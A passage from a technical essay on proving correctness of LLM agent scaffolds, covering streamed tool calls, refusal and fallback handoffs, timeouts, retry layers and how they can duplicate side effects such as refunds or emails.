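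Strict parsing detects when a single object is incomplete, but not when the response around it is. Suppose a response is meant to stop a server and start it again, but the token limit cuts off the second call. The call to stop the server still parses correctly, and a scaffold that runs it leaves the server down. A parser also can't detect that the API will withdraw a call later in the stream, because the call's text doesn't change.

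### When the model declines partway through

A safety classifier can decline a request after the scaffold has received part of the response. If no fallback model is available, the stream ends with the stop reason `refusal`. Anthropic instructs developers to discard the partial output, though the customer still pays for it. A chat program can remove text it has already displayed, but the user may have read it. If a scaffold has already run a tool by then, it has acted on a request that the API later refused.

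With a fallback model, the stream continues after the `fallback` block that marks the handoff. Anthropic writes that "nothing you have already received is invalidated." That is true of text. For some other kinds of block, the scaffold has to remove what it received when it sends the conversation back on the next turn:

| Block received | On the next turn |
|---|---|
| text | keep |
| `fallback` | keep in the same position |
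| any block after the last `fallback` block | keep |
| `thinking`, `redacted_thinking` or `connector_text` before the last `fallback` block | drop |
| call to one of the scaffold's own tools before the last `fallback` block | drop |
| call to a server tool before the last `fallback` block | keep if its result is there, otherwise drop |

The two kinds of tool call are probably treated differently because their results become available at different times. Anthropic runs server tools during the response, so their results can already be in the message at the handoff. The scaffold can return results from its own tools only in its next request, so those calls can't have results yet.

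Suppose an agent at an online store writes "I'll refund this order now" and calls a tool to issue a $40 refund. The scaffold runs the tool as soon as the call's block closes. A classifier then declines, and a fallback model takes over. The API gives the fallback model only the text, so its context includes the sentence about the refund but no sign that the refund was issued, and it may well call the tool again. On the next turn, the scaffold has to drop the original call, which leaves nowhere to put its result, so the conversation shows one refund even though the customer may have received two, for a total of $80.

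The scaffold could limit the damage by keeping its own log of actions and describing the first refund in its next message. But the same response may already contain the second call, and a scaffold that runs each tool as soon as its block closes would run that call too.

Waiting for the first `fallback` block would not be enough either, because a response can contain several and the rules refer to the last one. If the first fallback model makes a tool call and is then declined as well, the scaffold has to drop that call too. Only the end of the stream shows which `fallback` block was the last.

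Without streaming, the API leaves out the partial output of the model that declined and does not pass it to the fallback model, so the fallback model writes the whole answer. If the same request is streamed, the response can combine text from both models. An operator who wants to exclude handoffs has to check the client as well as the request, because Anthropic's SDK has an optional component that retries refusals on another model and joins the second stream to the first.

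### The condition on prefixes

The `Outcome` type from the formal model is enough for a scaffold that waits for the call to end before acting. If the scaffold can act while a stream is still arriving, the formal model needs to represent the individual events.

For a request *q*, three definitions are enough:

- `T(q)` is the set of event sequences that the scaffold may have received at some moment.
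- `Com(s)` is the set of tool calls that count as committed after the sequence `s`.
- `Irr(s)` is the set of irreversible actions that the scaffold may have started by the time it has received `s`.

The proof then has three parts, each with a name:

```
Prefix:     if s is in T(q) and p is a prefix of s, then p is in T(q)
Stable:     if p and s are in T(q) and p is a prefix of s,
            then every call in Com(p) is also in Com(s)
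Committed:  for every s in T(q), every action in Irr(s)
            is run(c) for some call c in Com(s)
```

`Prefix` is a requirement on the model of the stream. It states that the scaffold may find itself at any point in a sequence, and the adversary under demonic choice may end the stream there. A broken connection needs no separate entry in the model, since it is just a prefix that never grows. (The same prefix also represents a stream that stalls without closing, which the scaffold can't detect without a timer.)

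`Stable` requires a commit point chosen so that the API never withdraws committed output. Committing each call when its block closes violates this requirement. Let `p` be the events through the closing of the refund call's block, and let `s` be `p` followed by a handoff and the fallback model's answer. The refund call is in `Com(p)` but not in `Com(s)`. Committing calls only at `message_stop` satisfies `Stable`, because `Com` is empty for every shorter sequence and no event follows `message_stop`.

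`Committed`, the requirement on the scaffold, formalises the rule that tools should not run on unfinished output, at least when their effects are irreversible.

A verifier who leaves out `Prefix` can easily get a false proof. Suppose `T(q)` contains only complete streams that end with the stop reason `tool_use`, and the scaffold runs each tool when its block closes. At the end of every stream in `T(q)`, all the tools that ran belong to committed calls, so `Committed` holds. Once prefixes are included, the verifier finds the sequence that ends just after the block closes, where `Committed` fails because a tool has run while `Com` is still empty.

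The verifier has to add sequences in which an error event, a refusal, a handoff or a token limit follows a closed block, because closure under prefixes does not produce these other bad endings. It can take each of them from the provider's documentation, and it should allow an unknown event anywhere in a sequence.

A scaffold that meets the condition can be quite short:

```
buffer = []
for event in stream:
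    add event to buffer
    if event is message_stop:
        r = assemble(buffer)        # with a strict parser
        if r.stop_reason == "tool_use":
            run the tool calls after the last fallback block
            record(task, "closed: done")
            return
record(task, "closed: failed")
```

The proof of `Committed` is by induction on the number of events. `Committed` holds before the first event because no tool has run. Every event other than `message_stop` changes only the buffer, so one check covers all of them, including any types Anthropic adds later. The remaining check is for `message_stop`, where the stop reason and the position of the `fallback` blocks determine which calls may run.

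The last line closes the task if the stream ends without a final event or an exception, as can happen in some libraries. The code still needs an exception handler and a timer, and it records refusals as failed instead of declined. None of these gaps affects `Committed`, which is a safety property.

Anthropic reserves the right to add event types and asks developers to handle unknown ones gracefully. Ignoring an unfamiliar event is harmless if the event only adds information. But new kinds of content can also withdraw earlier tool calls, as the `fallback` block does, although only scaffolds that have opted in should receive that block. A cautious scaffold would therefore treat a response with an unfamiliar event or block as `Unknown` and run no tools from it. However, a harmless addition by the provider could then stop every task until someone updates the code.

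### What early action saves

Developers act on unfinished streams to save time. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* gave a single timing example, in which the first part of a search query took 15 seconds to arrive with validation and 3 seconds without it. Those times cover only the first fragment to reach the scaffold, and the tool still has to wait for the rest of its arguments. Programs that display a long document while the model writes it benefit most, and they don't need a commit point.

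Running a tool when its block closes saves at most the time between the block closing and the stream ending. The saving is close to zero if the response contains one tool call at the end, but it can be larger if there are several calls. Suppose the model makes three calls, each of which takes 4 seconds to generate and 5 seconds to run. If the scaffold waits for the stream to end and then runs the tools one after another, the last one finishes after 12 + 15 = 27 seconds. If it starts each tool as early as possible, still one at a time, the last one finishes after 4 + 15 = 19 seconds. If the tools can run at the same time, starting them early doesn't make the last one finish sooner in this example, because the third call arrives after 12 seconds either way and its tool finishes after 17.

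Acting early saves those 8 seconds but gives the operator more to prove. Any action that starts before the commit point must be reversible, and the scaffold must reverse it whenever the stream ends badly. A scaffold that waits needs only a safety proof, but one that acts early also needs a liveness proof, which shows that the undo step eventually happens. That proof has to cover an error, a refusal, a handoff, a silent connection, and a crash of the scaffold itself between the action and the end of the stream. The scaffold therefore has to record each early action in permanent storage before starting it, so that it can find what to undo after a restart. The undo step can also fail, so it needs its own error handling.

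Reversal also has to restore the original state, which is often difficult. A scaffold can "delete" a directory early by moving it to a holding area, then move it back if needed, but any program that needed the directory in the meantime will have failed. A new charge can reverse a refund, but the customer will see both, and an email can't be recalled.

A better compromise is to split the work. The scaffold can write a new file under a temporary name while the stream is still open and rename it after the commit point, or open a database transaction before that point and commit it afterwards. If the stream ends badly, the leftover file takes up space but changes nothing that other programs use. Reading data early is usually safe too, but a request to a web address can carry private information in the address itself, which matters for agents exposed to hostile text. Once another server has received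 that information, discarding the response does not take it back. Such a request therefore counts as irreversible for `Irr`, even though it only reads a page.

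## Calls that never return and what a timeout establishes

When a stream stalls without closing, the scaffold has some output but receives no further events. A request without streaming can leave it with no output. The formal model treats both cases as divergence, so no scaffold that may reach the call can be proved totally correct. A timer can remove the divergence, but client libraries' default timers often don't.

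### Where the silence comes from

A connection can fail without either end detecting it. Routers and firewalls keep a record of each open connection passing through them, and some discard the record after a period without traffic. The scaffold's machine still treats the connection as open and waits for data that can no longer arrive. Non-streaming requests are most at risk because no data flows while the model generates the response.

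Anthropic recommends streaming for long requests, and its SDKs turn on TCP keep-alive, which makes the operating system send small probes over an idle connection. The probes count as traffic and can reveal that the other machine has gone, but not that the server program has stalled, because the other machine's operating system answers them.

A server can also send nothing because the request is waiting in a queue or because the program handling it has stopped making progress. Without streaming, both look the same as a model generating a long answer.

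A request that times out may never have reached the server. In *Intermittent timeouts in the SDK*, abhinavtk97 reported that some streaming requests from Anthropic's Agent SDK timed out after ten minutes and left no log entry on the team's own server. The reporter suspected that the requests had got stuck in the client, but the cause is unclear.

The remaining cause is a model that keeps generating.

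### Generation that does not reach an end token

A language model ends its output by producing a special end token. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that common methods of choosing tokens can run forever and never produce that token, even with a model that would otherwise stop.

If the end token has a probability of at least ξ at every step and the system samples from all tokens, the chance that the output is still going after *t* tokens is at most (1 − ξ)^*t*, which approaches zero as *t* grows. With ξ = 0.001, it is at most about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 tokens. But many systems consider only some of the tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, top-k sampling chooses among the *k* most likely, and nucleus sampling chooses from the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability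 passes a threshold. Welleck and colleagues built a network in which the end token is always the least likely. Sampling from all tokens still ends with probability one, but any method that leaves out the least likely token runs forever.

The problem also occurred in practice. With greedy decoding, 37.91% of continuations from the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 had not ended after 500 tokens. Welleck and colleagues changed the model so that the probability of the end token rises at every step. All of its continuations then ended within the limit, but its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20.92 to 27.25. For top-k and nucleus sampling, they proposed always keeping the end token among the candidates, which makes the output end with probability one.

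Proving termination under demonic choice requires more than that, because the adversary can pick a token other than the stop token at every step. A run that never ends is therefore still possible in the formal model, although its probability is zero.

Reasoning models have made endless repetition common again. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 items appeared at least 20 times. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%.

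One of their explanations is that a small model can't distinguish the steps that would make progress from those that wouldn't, so it spreads probability across all of them. An easy step, such as restating a known fact, keeps its full share. If the easy step has a probability of 0.3 and five indistinguishable steps share the remaining 0.7, each of the five gets 0.14. Greedy decoding then restates the fact, arrives at a similar choice and restates it again. Making the sampling more random removed most of the loops, but the small models still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B.

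Commercial models loop too, at least on tasks that provoke it. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 such tasks, including long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With default settings, the models they tested through an API looped on 4.71% (Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking) to 23.43% (MiMo-V2-Flash with thinking) of the tasks. The same models hardly ever looped on two ordinary benchmarks. Newer models may loop at different rates.

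An output limit turns a loop into a `Truncated` outcome, whatever tokens the adversary picks. It also ends loops in hidden reasoning if it counts reasoning tokens, as OpenAI's does. The limit may lose few correct answers. According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model either solved hard problems in under 2,000 tokens, with 88% accuracy, or went on for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, with 0.6% accuracy. A limit of 10,000 tokens would lose almost none of that model's correct answers, though a larger model may make better use of long reasoning.

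An output limit caps the number of tokens but not the time they take. If a server stalls after 300 tokens, the response will never reach a 10,000-token limit, so the scaffold also needs a timeout.

### Three timers

| Timer | What it limits | Hangs it ends | Hangs it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | the time to open a connection | a server that the scaffold can't reach | anything after the connection opens |
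| Gap | the time between two pieces of data | a dropped connection, a silent server | a stream that keeps sending something |
| Whole call | the time from start to finish | all of them, if the timer works | none |

The gap timer is the easiest to mistake for a limit on the whole call. If the limit is 60 seconds and the server sends one event every 50 seconds, the timer restarts with each event and never fires. A stream of 100,000 events would then last 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days. A real server is unlikely to do this, but a gap timer doesn't prevent it, so a proof can't assume it won't happen. Only a deadline on the whole call gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of events.

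A gap timer is still useful alongside a deadline because it can detect a dead stream after one minute when the deadline is half an hour. Without streaming, the timer's limit has to be longer than the slowest acceptable answer takes, since the first data may not arrive until the model has finished.

The deadline has to allow for long answers. Anthropic's *TypeScript SDK* includes a formula based on a rate of 128,000 tokens an hour, or about 36 a second. At that rate, a 64,000-token response takes 30 minutes, so a 15-minute deadline would turn many good responses into failures. An operator can set the deadline by converting the output limit to a time and adding a margin for queueing.

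### What the SDKs time by default

A setting called `timeout` can mean any of the three timers. Anthropic's *Python SDK* gives a default of ten minutes and accepts either a number or a `Timeout` object from httpx2, the HTTP library it uses. Pydantic's *Timeouts*, which documents httpx2, describes separate limits for opening a connection, sending a chunk of data, receiving a chunk, and getting a free connection from the pool that a program's requests share. A single number sets all four. If the SDK passes its number to httpx2 unchanged, the ten minutes is a gap limit, and a stream that keeps sending data can run for much longer.

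| Client library | Default | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|---|
| httpx2 on its own | 5 seconds | each wait for data or a connection |
| Anthropic, Python | 10 minutes | each wait for data or a connection |
| Anthropic, TypeScript | 10 minutes, or up to 60 without streaming | the request until the response starts |
| OpenAI, Ruby | 10 minutes | the whole stream |
| OpenAI, Java | a default deadline | the whole stream |

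The entries for OpenAI's libraries come from comments in OpenAI's sample code, which raises the timeout to 30 minutes because a long response could exceed the default. The comment for Java doesn't include the default value.

The TypeScript entry is based partly on a change proposed to Anthropic's library in March 2026. In *feat(streaming): add idleTimeout option for detecting stalled streams*, simran10meta (2026) wrote that the existing timeout covers only the initial request, so a program hangs indefinitely if the server stops sending data without closing the connection. The change would add a timer for gaps between data. It is unclear whether Anthropic has adopted the proposal, so an operator should test this case. A scaffold can set its own timer and call `stream.controller.abort()`, which Anthropic documents as a way to cancel a stream.

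The 60-minute figure is also uncertain. Anthropic states that the TypeScript library scales its default timeout with `max_tokens` for non-streaming requests, up to an hour. But the library normally raises an error instead of sending a request that long, unless the developer sets a timeout. Setting the timeout explicitly removes the uncertainty about the default.

Keep-alive messages affect these timers in different ways. Anthropic's `ping` events are ordinary data on the connection, so by httpx2's definition each one restarts the timer for receiving data. TCP probes don't restart it because they contain no data for the program. OpenAI also sends `keepalive` events, which its Python sample handles in the same loop as other events. Its Ruby library filters them out before the scaffold receives them, so a scaffold's own event timer in Ruby would keep running while a timer at the HTTP level restarted.

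A gap timer can fail to detect that a model has stopped if the server keeps sending pings, because each ping resets the timer. A scaffold could use a timer that ignores pings, but it would also end healthy calls in which the model reasons for minutes without producing any visible events.

Timers below the SDK can also end a call. The OpenAI forum post *200 OK from /v1/responses but body times out (UND_ERR_BODY_TIMEOUT)* describes calls to GPT-5.2 that returned status 200 and then failed when undici, Node.js's built-in HTTP client, stopped waiting for the body. The SDK reported this as "Failed to process successful response". In *Possible cause of hung response errors using Gemini API*, a developer advises setting undici's timers separately because the timeout in Google's SDK doesn't change them, so raising only the SDK's limit may have no effect.

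### How a deadline restores total correctness

The rule for a model call had the condition `not Div(q)`, which nobody can establish for a remote service. A deadline of `D` seconds replaces it with a condition about the scaffold:

```
wp(r := call(q) within D, Q, X) =
      for every o in Ret(q):  Q[r := o]
  and for every o in Exc(q):  X[e := o]
  and X[e := Timeout]
```

The last line requires the exceptional postcondition to hold when the deadline passes. `Timeout` is a new error under `Failed`, and it can come with partial output if the scaffold was reading a stream.

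A scaffold can meet this condition with an ordinary error handler:

```
record(task, "open")
try:
    r = call(model, task, tools) within 1800
catch:
    record(task, "closed: failed")
    return
handle(r)
```

We assume that `handle(r)` always ends and closes the task. After a timeout, the handler closes the task and the program returns, so the condition needed before the call is `true`. Without the deadline, that condition was `false`, however well the handler was written. We can now prove the operator's second property, that every task ends in a recorded state.

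The rule is correct only if the deadline works as written, which depends on four conditions.

A timeout works only if its timer fires. In a single-threaded program, such as most Node.js servers, a timer can't run while other code occupies the thread, so a parser stuck in a long computation delays it indefinitely. The timer must also start before the SDK starts waiting for a free connection, because a few hung streams can use up the whole pool and leave new calls waiting. If the scaffold crashes, its timers are lost, and another program has to close the open tasks.

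Cancelling a call that has timed out must not block the scaffold. For example, Python's `asyncio.wait_for` cancels a call when its time is up, but then waits for it to stop. If the call's cleanup code tries to exchange a last message with a server that no longer responds, the scaffold hangs in the cancellation instead of the call. Leaving the call to run in a separate thread avoids the wait, but a response can arrive after the scaffold has closed the task. The scaffold has to discard that response, or it may run a tool for a task it has recorded as failed.

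The handler also has to finish. Here it writes one record, but a write to a remote database can hang just as a model call can. If the handler asks a fallback model for an answer, that call needs its own deadline.

The deadline must cover everything the SDK does for one call, including retries, because a timer inside the SDK applies to each attempt separately. Anthropic's SDK retries twice by default, so if each of the three attempts waits ten minutes, the scaffold waits half an hour, plus the pauses between attempts.

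If all four conditions hold, the proof also limits how long a run of calls can take. If each call has a deadline of 30 minutes, and cancellation and the handler together add at most 15 seconds per call, twenty calls in a row take at most 10 hours and 5 minutes, not counting time spent on tools. The time limit also means that every call ends, which Liu's termination theorem assumes.

### What the scaffold still doesn't know

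A timeout shows that no complete response reached the scaffold in time. It does not show why. Several histories look the same from the scaffold's side:

| What happened | What the provider did with the request |
|---|---|
| The request was lost on the way | nothing |
| The request is still in a queue | nothing yet |
| The server is slow | part of the work, with more to come |
| The server crashed | part of the work, or all of it |
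| The response was lost on the way back | all of the work |

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) describes the same limit in systems with no upper bound on how long a computer or a message may take, where nobody can tell a computer that has stopped from one that is very slow. The paper proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a group of computers in such a system reaches agreement if even one of them may stop. A deadline lets the scaffold stop waiting, but it adds no information about the server. If the provider guaranteed that no response would arrive after 20 minutes, silence up to that point would establish that none was coming. Anthropic mentions a time limit on its servers, but its error reference gives no figure, and such a limit wouldn't cover delays in the network.

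Unlike a client-side timeout, a timeout error sent by the server, such as Anthropic's 504, shows that the request reached the provider's systems. Such a call has ended in an ordinary `Failed` outcome.

A scaffold that closes the connection gets no confirmation that the request was cancelled. OpenAI instructs developers to cancel an ordinary request by terminating the connection, but if the network has already dropped that connection, the server may not detect the cancellation.

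For the five-line scaffold, a timeout mostly leaves the cost uncertain, because the provider may still charge for the output. The scaffold runs its tool itself and never received a complete tool call, so it can correctly record that the tool did not run.

A call that times out may still have affected other systems if the provider runs its tools. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists tools for the Responses API that include connections to third-party systems, which the model can use before the response reaches the scaffold. If one of them can send email, a call that timed out may have sent a message, and it may still send one after the scaffold has closed the task. A formal model should therefore leave the state of the third-party system arbitrary after `Timeout` and allow it to change later. The record "closed: failed" should also note that the effects are unknown, because anyone who repeats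 the call could cause the same effect twice.

### Requests that continue without a connection

OpenAI's background mode reduces this uncertainty by separating the work from the connection. If a request sets `background` to true, the API starts the work and returns a response object with an identifier. The scaffold then polls the object's status every few seconds. The status is `queued` or `in_progress` at first, and later `completed`, `failed`, `incomplete` or `cancelled`. If one status request times out, the scaffold can send another without starting new work.

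A scaffold can also stream a background response. Each event has a sequence number, and after a broken connection the scaffold can resume from the last number it received. Keep-alive events have their own numbering, so OpenAI's sample code skips them when storing the position.

Background mode doesn't remove the need for a deadline. Most of OpenAI's polling samples amount to this loop:

```
while r.status is "queued" or "in_progress":
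    wait 2 seconds
    r = retrieve(r.id)
```

If a response stays in the queue forever, the scaffold keeps polling for it forever. The divergence has moved from the call into the scaffold's own loop, where a verifier can at least detect it. The loop needs a limit on its total time, and each status request needs its own deadline.

When the time limit passes, the scaffold can cancel the response by its identifier, but only if it is a background response. OpenAI states that cancelling a second time has no effect. In OpenAI's example, a cancelled response contains a three-line poem that looks finished, so a scaffold that checks only for text would accept it.

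Cancellation may not be final either. In *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, a July 2025 post on Microsoft's forum, Jha (2025) reported that a background request to GPT-4.1 had the status `cancelled` shortly after he cancelled it, but a few minutes later had the status `completed` and a full response. This is a single report, but if the fault still exists, a scaffold that starts a replacement request as soon as the status is `cancelled` could end up with two answers to the same task.

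The stored result can also disappear. Under OpenAI's zero-retention terms, the API keeps a project's response data for only about ten minutes. A scaffold that restarts after a longer outage may find no response under the identifier it saved, but the missing response doesn't show that the work was never done. The service can also fail. OpenAI's *Responses API errors when using background mode* (2026) records an incident on 13 March that affected background requests.

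The identifier is no help until it arrives, in the first reply or in the first event of a stream. If the connection breaks before then, the provider may be working on a response that the scaffold can neither check nor cancel, and the scaffold has no more information than after any other timeout. One of OpenAI's samples raises an error in this situation, with the message "The response stream ended before providing its ID."

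An identifier chosen by the scaffold would help, because the scaffold could store it before sending anything. Anthropic's batch service, which processes groups of requests without an open connection, comes close. The scaffold chooses a `custom_id` for each request in a batch, and Anthropic's library can list batches. A scaffold that never received the batch's identifier could look through recent batches and, once they have ended, search their results for its `custom_id`. A match shows that the provider received the request, but if there is none, the request may have been lost or may still be on its way.

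## What retries do to a proof

After a timeout, the scaffold can't determine whether the provider processed the request. Many client libraries then resend the request without notifying the scaffold. One call in the source code can therefore produce several network requests, and a proof that counts only the calls in the source may understate what a task costs, how long it takes and what it changes.

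### One call, several requests

Anthropic's Python SDK automatically retries a failed request up to two times, with a short pause that grows each time. It retries after connection errors, timeouts, the statuses 408, 409 and 429, and every status from 500 up. OpenAI's Python library retries the same errors and has the same defaults, including the ten-minute timeout. Setting `max_retries` to 0 turns retries off.

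OpenAI's library does not retry once the scaffold has started reading a stream, because a second attempt could duplicate output the application already has. The scaffold gets an exception instead.

SoftwareMill's third-party client does not retry a call that times out while waiting for the response. Its documentation, *Timeouts and retries*, explains that the server may have processed the request, so a retry could bill the customer twice. SoftwareMill says the official OpenAI and Anthropic SDKs follow the same rule, but both companies document that their Python libraries do retry timeouts.

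*API Dashboard Shows More Requests Than Sent via Python SDK*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes one request that OpenAI processed twice, under two identifiers, generating a response each time. A reply blames the library's hidden retry after a timeout, which is plausible, though nobody in the thread confirms it.

The five-line scaffold contains one model call, and a verifier can prove from the source that it makes at most one call per task. This limit doesn't apply to requests, because retries can send several requests within one call. Retries don't affect properties of the answer, since the scaffold still receives one outcome. But totals such as money spent, hours passed or emails sent depend on all the requests.

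### How attempts multiply

Retries often exist in several layers, because each developer adds them without looking at the layer below. Suppose the SDK makes up to three attempts, the scaffold calls the SDK up to three times, and a job queue starts the scaffold up to three times. When the service is down, the SDK sends three requests and raises an exception. The scaffold catches it and calls the SDK twice more, so the job fails after nine requests. The queue then restarts the job twice, for a total of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests, a number that appears nowhere in the code.

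The layers tend to react to the same failures. Temporal is a platform that runs long jobs and repeats steps that fail. Its *Retry policy from HTTP responses* lists 408, 409, 429, 500, 502, 503 and 504 as examples of retryable statuses. The two SDKs have already retried all of these by the time Temporal receives the error.

Settings that count retries are also easy to misread. Three retries mean four attempts, so a developer who sets all three layers to "3 retries" gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

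A job queue may repeat the whole job, not just the failed call. If an agent fails at step 15 and has not saved its progress, the restarted job begins at step 1 and runs the tools from the first 14 steps again. If the job restarts twice, a refund issued in step 4 could go out three times, even though the model call in that step never failed.

The simplest remedy is to retry in only one layer. If the operator sets `max_retries` to 0 and limits the queue to one attempt, the only remaining retry loop is in the scaffold's code, where a verifier can examine it. The operator then has to handle scaffold crashes separately, since the queue no longer restarts the job.

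### The cost bound in λ_A

A theorem in Liu's calculus for agents states that if a loop is limited to *n* steps and each call to a model or tool costs at most *c*, the whole run costs at most *n* × *c*. In Liu's example, an agent with 20 steps and a model that costs $0.01 per call can cost at most $0.20.

The number of calls per step is unclear even without retries. The proof assumes at most one, but describes a step as a call to the model followed by a call to a tool. Liu's evaluation counts two, so a 20-step research agent is allowed 40 calls, at a maximum cost of $0.40. The agent made 15 calls. If tools are free, the model's 20 calls cost at most $0.20.

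Retries change the result much more. The following figures assume that the provider bills every attempt and that each attempt takes the full ten minutes. They exclude the pauses between attempts.

| Layers that retry | Requests per step | Maximum cost of 20 steps | Longest wait for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | $0.20 | 10 minutes |
| SDK | 3 | $0.60 | 30 minutes |
| SDK and scaffold | 9 | $1.80 | 1.5 hours |
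| SDK, scaffold and job queue | 27 | $5.40 | 4.5 hours |

Most failures waste less than this. A request that hits a rate limit, for example, usually fails quickly and produces no output. But when an answer takes longer than the timeout, Anthropic warns that the client closes the connection and retries without having received a response. If the timeout is 20 seconds, as in Anthropic's sample code, and the answer takes 25 seconds to generate, the provider could generate it 27 times without the scaffold ever receiving it.

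The theorem's formula still works if *c* is the most a call can cost with all its attempts included, which here is $0.27, rather than the price of one request. This is easy to miss in Liu's formal model because no call in it ever fails. Liu's Python implementation also has a guard that can repeat a step up to a set number of times if the output fails a test. The guard in the calculus tests the output only once, so the theorem doesn't count these repetitions either, although they are visible in the source.

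The waits add up to 90 hours for 20 steps. A deadline on each call doesn't necessarily shorten this. If a 30-minute deadline covers all three of the SDK's attempts, the other two layers can still make the call nine times, which again comes to 4.5 hours per step. To limit the total time for a task, the operator needs a deadline on the task itself, stored with the job so that a restart does not reset it.

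### When a second attempt does harm

A call that only generates text is safe to repeat, apart from the cost, because the scaffold uses one answer and the others change nothing outside the provider's systems. The second answer may differ from the first, but demonic choice already allows for any answer.

Retries are also safe for the scaffold's own tools if the scaffold waits for the commit point before running them, because a failed attempt then never runs a tool. A scaffold that starts tools early and then retries a broken stream can run the same tool twice.

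Retries are risky when the first attempt may have had effects on the provider's side. If a request times out after one of the provider's tools has sent an email, an automatic retry can send a second one before the scaffold detects a problem. Similarly, if the provider appends each request to a stored conversation, a retry may add the user's message twice, and the model's input on the next turn will include both copies.

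OpenAI states that its library retries a request only when it can safely resend the body. "Safely" seems to mean that the library can still produce the same bytes, which it can't do for some uploads that can be read only once. Meeting this condition does not establish that the first attempt had no effect.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding $40 to an account is not. Idempotent operations are enough to make retries safe for ordinary services, but not for a language model, because each attempt generates a new response and may lead to a different action. If the first attempt books a meeting room for ten o'clock and the second books it for eleven, the customer has two bookings, even if each booking is idempotent.

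The rule for model calls has to represent these effects. So far it has assumed that a call changes only the variable that receives the result. Let `w` stand for the state that the provider's tools share with the outside world, and let `attempt(q)` be a single request with a deadline:

```
wp(r := attempt(q), Q, X) =
      for every (o, v) in Ret(q, w):  Q[r := o, w := v]
  and for every (o, v) in Exc(q, w):  X[e := o, w := v]
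```

`Ret` and `Exc` now contain pairs of an outcome `o` and a state `v` in which the attempt may leave the world. The timeout is an outcome in `Exc`, and its pairs must include states where the tool ran and states where it did not.

The SDK's call is then a small program built from attempts:

```
repeat up to 3 times:
    try:
        return attempt(q)
    catch e:
        if e is not retryable: raise e
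raise e
```

Suppose `w` contains a count of emails sent, and each attempt can send at most one. A verifier that treats the SDK's call as a single attempt can prove that a task sends at most one email. If the model includes the retry loop, the verifier finds a counterexample in which the first attempt sends the email and times out, and the second sends another and returns normally. The return value is the same as in a run with no timeout, so no check on the response would reveal the duplicate.

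An operator can turn off automatic retries for requests whose server-side tools have lasting effects, and have a person examine any timeout. Another remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier the client sends with every attempt so that the server does the work once and returns the stored result to later attempts. Neither company's Python SDK documentation describes such a key for model calls, so a proof shouldn't assume one.

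### Failures that an identical retry cannot cure

Some requests fail every time until somebody changes something:

| Failure | Why repeating it doesn't help | What might |
|---|---|---|
| 400 for an altered reasoning block | the conversation still contains the mismatch | removing the affected blocks |
| 400 for a spending limit the customer set | the limit still applies | raising the limit |
| 429 for a usage tier's spending cap | the cap still applies | waiting until access resumes |
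| 401 for a revoked key | the key stays revoked | a new key |
| Timeout on an answer that takes too long | the next answer will probably take as long | streaming, or a longer timeout |

The SDKs do not retry a 400 or a 401 by default, but they appear to decide whether to retry a 429 from the status code alone, so a scaffold that has reached its spending cap will probably send two pointless retries. OpenAI's 429 is ambiguous in the same way, since *How to handle rate limits* shows an exceeded quota reported as a rate-limit error with that status. For a 409, Anthropic advises developers to resolve the conflict before they retry, but its SDK retries at once.

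Anthropic notes that if code has altered a reasoning block, resending the history fails even after a developer fixes the code, because the mismatch is in the saved conversation. A queue that restarts the job after the fix will therefore hit the same error. To continue, the scaffold can remove the block named in the error message and every later reasoning block, then retry once.

A scaffold without an attempt limit can turn any of these failures into an endless loop:

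```
record(task, "open")
while true:
    try:
        r = call(model, task, tools) within 1800
        break
    catch:
        wait 10 seconds
handle(r)
```

If someone revokes the API key, the loop repeats the request up to 8,640 times a day and the task stays open, even though each call has a deadline and each exception has a handler. A proof of partial correctness would still succeed, as it does when a call hangs.

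A counter restores total correctness:

```
record(task, "open")
r = none
attempts = 3
while r is none and attempts > 0:
    attempts = attempts - 1
    try:
        r = call(model, task, tools) within 1800
    catch e:
        if permanent(e): attempts = 0
        else: wait 10 seconds
if r is none:
    record(task, "closed: failed")
else:
    handle(r)
```

The proof uses a variant, a whole number that gets smaller in every round of a loop and can't fall below zero. Here the variant is `attempts`, which starts at three, so the loop ends after at most three rounds whichever outcomes the adversary picks. Both branches after the loop close the task.

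The function `permanent` decides whether a retry is pointless, and the termination proof doesn't depend on its answers being correct. If it misses a permanent failure, the scaffold wastes two attempts. If it classifies a temporary failure as permanent, the scaffold stops retrying too early. The task closes either way, so a developer can improve the function without repeating the proof, as long as the function still returns and has no side effects. Outer layers can use the same classification. Temporal's sample code converts an HTTP response into an error that records whether to retry and how long to wait, which can stop the job from repeating a failure that the inner layer has already identified as permanent.

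`handle(r)` is outside the `try` block because an exception from a tool would otherwise make the scaffold request a new response from the model. The tool might already have issued a refund before it failed, and the new response could request the refund again.

Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, studied real retry bugs in conventional software. About two thirds came from bad retry policies and one third from broken retry mechanisms. The endless loop above is a policy fault, since it repeats requests that it should give up on. Calling `handle(r)` inside the `try` block is closer to a mechanism fault, because the retry repeats more work than it should.

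Their study also explains why such bugs survive. A search for loops will miss a retry that puts a task back into a queue or is a transition in a state machine. Testing requires simulating temporary errors and writing checks specifically for retries. Stoica and colleagues found that retries are hard to analyze with traditional program analysis because developers write them in ad hoc ways, but that large language models can be well suited to analyzing them. Agents may have a different mix of faults, since a repeated model call can return a different action.

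### What "retry until it works" assumes

If a retry loop has no attempt limit, a proof that it ends needs an extra assumption, because under demonic choice the adversary can make every attempt fail. Developers sometimes leave out the limit because they expect the service to recover eventually.

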